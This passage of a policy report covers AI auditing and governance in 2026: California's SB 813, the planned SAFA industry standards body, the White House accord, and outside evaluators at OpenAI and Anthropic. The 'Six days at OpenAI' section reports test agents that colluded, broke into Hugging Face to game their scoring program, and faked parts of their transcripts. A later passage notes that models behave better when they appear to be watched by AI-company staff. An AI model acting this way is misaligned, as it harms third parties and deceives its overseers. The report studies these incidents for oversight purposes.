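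Legislators then removed the protection in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive summaries, shows that a later version replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption: a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. By January 2026 the presumption was gone too, and the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety to designate IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still lists Fathom as the source of that version. Later amendments removed the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

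Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating an IVO, requirements for applications, and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report on its methods and funding every year, and can redact trade secrets or anything that endangers security if it describes what it removed and why.

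The statute does not include the immunity proposed earlier. An audit against a standard identified by the state is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Heron's developer could show a jury a good audit, and the jury could still find the company negligent. McNerney's office accurately describes the framework as voluntary, since nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or sell a model in California. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

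Under SB 813, the state accredits independent verification organizations (IVOs) to examine models rather than examining the models itself. The statute defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. That law includes the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. An audit of Heron could therefore amount to checking whether the company follows its own policy, which is the easiest standard to meet. An IVO can propose its own benchmarks and methods, but the statute gives it no right to access a model if the developer refuses.

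Under the statute, an auditor can be a person, a company, a university or a non-profit. The definition doesn't require it to be American, so the London evaluator could apply. The agency has to consider international auditing standards when it writes its criteria. As far as practicable, it must also accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. If the agency applies that clause to foreign requirements, an audit done for the EU could also meet California's. A hospital in Estonia could use California's list of IVOs to decide whose report to trust, though no European authority would have to.

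### Other American laws and bills

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. At one point, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 did. Registration is a separate step from designation as an IVO. Customers can use the registry to check whether an auditor exists and accepts some rules, while designation should give them some evidence of its expertise.

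*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. Connecticut has a reasonable claim to being first, since it enacted a pilot scheme in the spring of 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court without protecting it entirely, so Connecticut kept some of the legal protection for certified companies that California gave up. The same essay says that SB 813 failed, but only its liability shield did, and Newsom signed the bill without it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs.

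These schemes are all voluntary for developers. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires developers to use an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

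That is the closest thing in American politics to Hadfield and Clark's model, although the audits would examine how companies handle risk more than any outcome the government could measure. A federal scheme would also be easier for other countries to deal with. Australia could ask one American authority how it supervises its IVOs, when it might otherwise have to compare California's criteria with Connecticut's. American developers would find it harder to play one state's auditors off against another's. But with a single federal licence, foreign buyers would have no alternative to rely on if the federal government supervised the IVOs badly.

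### Who chooses and pays the verifier

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. AI Frontiers regards this as the main defect of the approach, because a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a financial reason to be lenient.

Credit rating agencies are the obvious precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to another agency if they expected a better grade. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later lost most of their value. Hadfield and Clark emphasise instead that the agencies were legally protected from liability for mistaken ratings and that no government formally supervised them. Because all of these conditions held at once, the crisis can't show which of them caused the failure. It does suggest that combining payment by the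 client, legal protection and weak supervision is dangerous, and the 2025 draft of SB 813 could have combined them again if supervision had been weak.

Supporters of private regulators give several reasons to expect them to stay strict. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a lenient regulator should lose its licence, and its rivals have a commercial reason to report it. Bova and colleagues add that a company would find it hard to collude with many regulators at once, and that some developers might pay more for a prestigious verifier because customers trust it. These arguments are better suited to an industry with hundreds of companies. If three verifiers share six developers, each verifier may prefer not to report the others, and customers have few cases to help them judge which verifier deserves its reputation.

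In California, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but no part of the payment may depend on the result. The rule prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but Heron's developer can still take next year's audit elsewhere after a bad report, and both sides know that when they sign the first contract. The 2025 draft had a stronger deterrent in one respect, since the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That resembled the vigilant incentives in Bova and colleagues' model, because the certifier would have been penalized for what it missed. The statute has the agency consider misconduct, incompetence and conflicts of interest, but doesn't list harm from an audited model as a separate ground.

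The agency could take less drastic steps to weaken the link between a verifier and its client, such as assigning verifiers to developers or collecting the fees itself and passing them on. Stein and colleagues recommended that a public body appoint the auditor when the risks are serious and the tests immature. Making these appointments would take little administration because there are only a few developers. Verifiers would then have to compete for appointments, which might reward political connections as much as good tests.

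AI Frontiers would replace paid verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. The developer would have to insure against harm from its models, and an insurer that accepted a flattering account of Heron's safety could lose its own money on claims. The insurer would therefore have a reason to send its own experts and charge more for dangerous practices, and it could refuse cover if the developer kept the experts out. Ship classification began this way, with insurers who wanted an opinion that the shipowner hadn't paid for. An insurer can also cover claims in several countries under one policy, so its inspection of Heron could benefit victims in Estonia as well as in California.

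Insurers care about the damages that a court might order, so harm that nobody can prove or sue over doesn't affect the premium. Compulsory insurance is therefore a bad match for Ball's proposal, because the more claims a statute blocks, the less an insurer stands to lose and the less reason it has to inspect anything. An insurer also has little reason to spend money on preventing the part of a loss that exceeds its capital, since an accident that large would bankrupt it whatever premium it had charged.

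Insurers may also refuse to cover frontier AI. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care centres found insurance unaffordable or unavailable because nobody could predict what the courts would award. Congress eventually set up a separate compensation programme to keep vaccine makers in business. Frontier AI has far less accident data than vaccines had, and some insurers already exclude it. A law requiring cover that no one would sell would amount to a ban on frontier models. A legislature that didn't want a ban would probably lower the required amount or promise public money. If the government backed the insurers with public money, it would have to check their work, much as it would have had to check the verifiers.

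Insurance seems most useful for ordinary losses, such as fraud or a failed hospital system, where claims are frequent enough to price. For very large, rare disasters, insurance would probably have to supplement an inspector the developer can't choose.

### How far a state's law can reach

If California made its scheme compulsory, developers in other states would raise constitutional objections. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden trade between states far more than the local benefit justifies. Some older Supreme Court decisions also contain language against state laws that control commerce wholly outside the state. A developer in Texas could argue that a Californian rule on training does this, because the developer can't sensibly train separate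 frontier models for California and everyone else.

That argument has been harder to win since the Supreme Court decided National Pork Producers Council v. Ross in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The court let the ban stand, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business in other states. By analogy, California could probably require an audit of a model a Texan company sells to Californians. An audit requirement for a model the company trains and uses only in Texas would be much more doubtful, even though an accident there could hurt people in California.

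SB 813 mostly avoids the legal limits on delegating public power to private bodies because it doesn't require developers to do anything. A compulsory scheme that let private regulators impose fines would have to respect those limits. Congress could also override state laws in this area.

The Constitution is stricter about a state's dealings with foreign countries. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with the president's diplomacy over Holocaust claims. A California demand for a Chinese developer's records might face the same objection if the United States were negotiating with China about AI. States also need Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers, although courts interpret this requirement narrowly. The federal government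 sued in 2019 over an agreement that linked California's carbon market to Quebec's, and lost in a federal trial court the following year. An agreement between California and Estonia to accept each other's auditors might survive on similar reasoning, particularly if either side could leave at any time.

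## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

While American legislators argued over licences for private inspectors, the largest developers were planning their own inspection body. Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization in June 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published an essay with his own design for such a body, which the government would supervise. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to launch one without government supervision.

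### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

Hassabis wanted industry to fund the body and the US government to oversee it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, most of its board would be independent, with winners of the Turing Award in computing serving alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing about 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. If the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

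Hassabis's proposal was well timed, because the export control order that froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June had left the company negotiating for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. He offered the Trump administration a procedure other than a government licence. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a body of this kind under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order. The process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

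OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan, who said the body would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most later information about SAFA comes from that one report and its anonymous sources.

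SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. In Heron's case, SAFA might decide that the model counts as frontier and approve the London evaluator to test it. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders haven't said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

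The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to add its own tests. One well-equipped laboratory would be cheaper than several small ones, each buying its own computing power. But SAFA would then be grading the models of the companies that fund it. It would also be competing with the auditors it accredits, whose work it is supposed to judge impartially.

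The candidates to lead SAFA come from both American parties. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 adds the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg, but reports that the companies hadn't yet contacted everyone on the list. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well but would have a conflict of interest, since METR might want SAFA's accreditation and Christiano already helps to govern OpenAI.

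Membership is undecided too. Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although 李 reports that SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. It is hard to see how the standards could apply to developers that have not joined.

As of early December 2026, SAFA doesn't seem to have opened or appointed anyone. An online report described a formal launch in early October, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed it.

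### What FINRA does, and what the SEC adds

The founders modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its money from their fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so brokers who dislike its rules generally cannot leave without giving up the business.

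When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the SEC, which normally publishes the draft for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners visit member firms and inspect their books, and they can demand documents and testimony. If they find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

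SAFA would have little of this without a law and a supervisor. Heron's developer could decline to join, or resign when an examiner asked for an embarrassing document, and still keep selling Heron. Nobody outside the industry would have to approve SAFA's rules. A company that SAFA treated unfairly could sue, but it could not appeal to a public agency.

Even with a supervisor, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG judged that at least 13 deserved the label, though it advises securities litigators and so isn't a neutral observer.

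### Giving public power to a private body

If the government made SAFA's rules compulsory, it would face a constitutional limit on delegating public power to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The court objected to companies regulating their own competitors. Four years later, it accepted a revised coal law under which producers could propose prices but a public commission set them. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public agency, and FINRA relies on SEC oversight to meet that test.

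Alpine Securities v. FINRA concerned how much the SEC must supervise FINRA. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier disciplinary order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, because Alpine could have gone out of business before any public official had looked at the decision. The court allowed FINRA to continue its case but not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or Alpine had missed the deadline to request a review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

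The ruling is preliminary and covers only expulsion without prior review, so most of FINRA's powers are unaffected. But it suggests that a compulsory AI body would need fast public review before it took away a company's right to do business. A new model would stay unreleased during the review, so the only effect would be a delay. The delay would be more dangerous if SAFA discovered that Heron, already on sale, could help someone make a pathogen. Unless the government acted itself, Heron might stay on the market until the review was over.

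A compulsory body would probably also need a new statute. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) both supervise self-regulatory organisations, but neither agency's powers extend to the safety of AI models. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations, but this overlooks the CFTC, which supervises a similar body for futures traders.

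As a purely private body, SAFA would avoid the delegation problem, because its members would accept the rules by contract and it would exercise no public power. But public supervision helps protect FINRA from competition law, and SAFA would lack that protection.

### Agreements between rivals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so competition law applies to their agreements on testing and release dates. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A shared test of what models know about pathogens would probably be lawful, particularly if each company remains free to do more.

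SAFA would face a greater antitrust risk if it excluded someone. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim because the SEC had no power to review that decision. Later rulings exempted some conduct that the SEC does supervise. If SAFA refused to accredit the London evaluator and its members then stopped hiring it, the evaluator could bring a similar claim, and SAFA would have no supervising agency to cite in its defense.

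A joint slowdown would be harder to defend. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering produces dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making nearly the same argument. Any one of them can lawfully slow down alone, but they want an agreement because a developer that does so risks losing customers to the others.

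Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work has to pay only for the actual damage it causes, instead of the triple damages an antitrust defendant normally pays. The body must have open and balanced procedures and a process for appeals, and the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge their plan, but private parties could still sue, and only a statutory exemption would remove the antitrust risk.

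EU law would apply to an agreement that the companies carried out in Europe, even if they signed it in California. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit or control "technical development", which fairly describes a joint slowdown. The companies would have to show that the agreement improved products or promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed no unnecessary restrictions and left real competition in place. The European Commission's guidelines are more favourable to technical standards, provided that anyone affected can help to write them, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply. A body open only to the three companies would have trouble meeting the first condition.

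In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had held regular meetings on exhaust-cleaning technology, and their technical cooperation was lawful apart from that agreement. SAFA's members could get into similar trouble if their minimum standard turned into an understanding that nobody would exceed it.

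### What authority it would have abroad

SAFA's contracts could cover events in any country. If Heron's developer promised to report incidents, the promise could apply to a failure at the Estonian hospital as well as one in Ohio. But the hospital might be unable to enforce that promise, and Estonia could ignore SAFA's tests.

Hassabis's compulsory version would apply to foreign developers that want to sell in the American market. Kahn compares it with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on drugs many other countries follow in practice. He notes that a government building a model for its own army wouldn't need American customers, so it could ignore the tests. The FDA comparison overstates SAFA's authority, because the FDA is a public agency that can keep a drug off the market.

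The chief executives of the other two companies have asked for more public authority than SAFA would have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals with Hassabis's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Such an agency would largely avoid the problems of private delegation and antitrust, since public officials would make the decisions. But its legal power over foreign developers would still come from control of the American market, as in Hassabis's plan.

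Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the United States, that certifies countries and companies. His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. Estonia might therefore need its own certificate before its hospital could use Heron. Altman's forum would have the most direct influence over other governments, and they would probably oppose it the most.

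Some governments are preparing their own rules. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government hasn't yet published a bill. It made the announcement on the day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of willing countries, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries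 such as India, Japan and Brazil should join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits.

Laws like these could create work for SAFA. Australia will need someone to carry out its independent evaluations, and it could recognise auditors that SAFA has accredited, much as flag states recognise classification societies. But Australian officials would want to know who could discipline SAFA for accrediting a careless auditor, and under the reported plan no public authority could.

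### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, the White House published a one-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign.

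The accord has won over Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed a new regulator. That is probably because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may audit or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omission she describes is serious. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors could address it, if Meta, Nvidia and xAI were willing to use the auditors it accredits.

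Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the accord by punishing companies that break a public promise. That might work against a company that hired no auditor, but a company that hired a lenient one would be much harder to punish because the accord doesn't specify how strict an auditor has to be.

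After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Outsiders can at least use these dates to check whether the companies are keeping their promises.

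BetaKit reports that the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose what frontier models can do and to follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce these commitments.

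Of SAFA's founders, only OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises in both Washington and Paris. A single set of SAFA tests that satisfied both documents would save them some duplication. Google has made no such promise to the six governments in Paris, though it could adopt the same tests voluntarily.

### Speed, expertise and self-interest

The case for letting the industry start by itself is mostly about money and skill. Hassabis wrote that attracting first-rate researchers and paying for large-scale testing would require substantial funding, mostly from industry. A private body could also update its tests faster than a government, an argument also made for regulatory markets. The Cato Institute likes the accord because companies can choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one.

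In July, Hassabis hoped to have a body working before the end of the year, but at the start of December the three companies apparently hadn't even announced one. Politics delayed it more than engineering did. Dropping government supervision may have been the only way for the companies to start at all while the administration was divided and Congress was busy with the midterm elections.

Critics worry that the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Axios points out that the three already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is about who writes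 them. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with that position.

Established companies have used a safety standard against a rival before. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the association's model electrical code, which many American states adopt as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court let the plastic company keep its damages. The steel companies had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes, but recruiting voters did not test it.

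SAFA could face a similar question over open-weight models. If it required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, no open-weight developer could comply, because it can't recall every copy. The rule might well be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more to the people who wrote the rule.

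The founders could also benefit from rules that are too weak. SAFA plans to define what the companies' existing promises mean in practice, and the companies have an incentive to prefer definitions they already meet. The majority-independent board in Hassabis's essay would offer some protection against both problems, but the reports don't say whether SAFA will have one. Such a board would still depend on the founders for its budget.

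## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

A few non-profits and companies that SAFA might accredit as auditors already test models for OpenAI and Anthropic, on terms each negotiates with the developer. METR (2026) describes an ordinary evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and gave METR remote access to the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's written reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

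An evaluator that works with a developer's consent can still publish unfavorable findings. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on confidential material from Anthropic, concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

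### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, and OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. Two METR employees conducted it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

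*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, and they took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

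The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a wider set that brought the total to about 1,300. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Without the return visits, the public account would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts. The return visits also let the investigators correct mistakes, such as reading an agent's name as the title of a phase in a joint project, which they didn't catch until the third visit.

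The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The transcripts themselves were also not fully reliable, because agents had faked small parts of about 7% of them. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out.

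The evaluators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could request more data, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Their agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design contributed to the agents' behaviour. It excluded the origin of that behaviour in training, any wider pattern of similar incidents, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

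METR charged nothing, as is its policy, though it accepted credits worth about $400,000 for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

To their credit, they also admit to a subtler pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A ban on fees can't solve this problem, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to come back.

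### What the companies promised, and what they signed

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

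Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing the redacted material.

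Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute. The third adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore needs approval to publish on the most dangerous subject any of the evaluators covers, although Anthropic may expand its rights after the review.

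OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four have narrower assignments than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether the company would notice it. Apollo can say publicly what it couldn't examine.

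METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges that it agreed to less. The scope of a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour, has not yet been agreed.

Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers,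 so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

The evaluators have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

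Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated chooses the evaluators' questions and witnesses. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the article's criticism. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says, correctly, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, but Altman's promise was clear enough without them.

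More access wouldn't solve every problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to people because a million documents are as useless as none. He also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Visiting only rarely would reduce that risk, but the auditors would learn too little. Rotating the auditors would help, and OpenAI's protocol includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

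Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators. In August Transluce reported that models' behaviour varies with who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, answers tended to be more cautious and reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using a company account might appear to be an employee and so see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

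No reported agreement at either company lets an evaluator stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty on the company to fix the faults they find. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside assessment compulsory for the largest American developers. For now, Anthropic could sell a model even if METR concluded that it was too dangerous. If METR published that conclusion, Anthropic would have to explain itself, which might deter a company that has built its reputation on safety.

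### The dismissals at OpenAI

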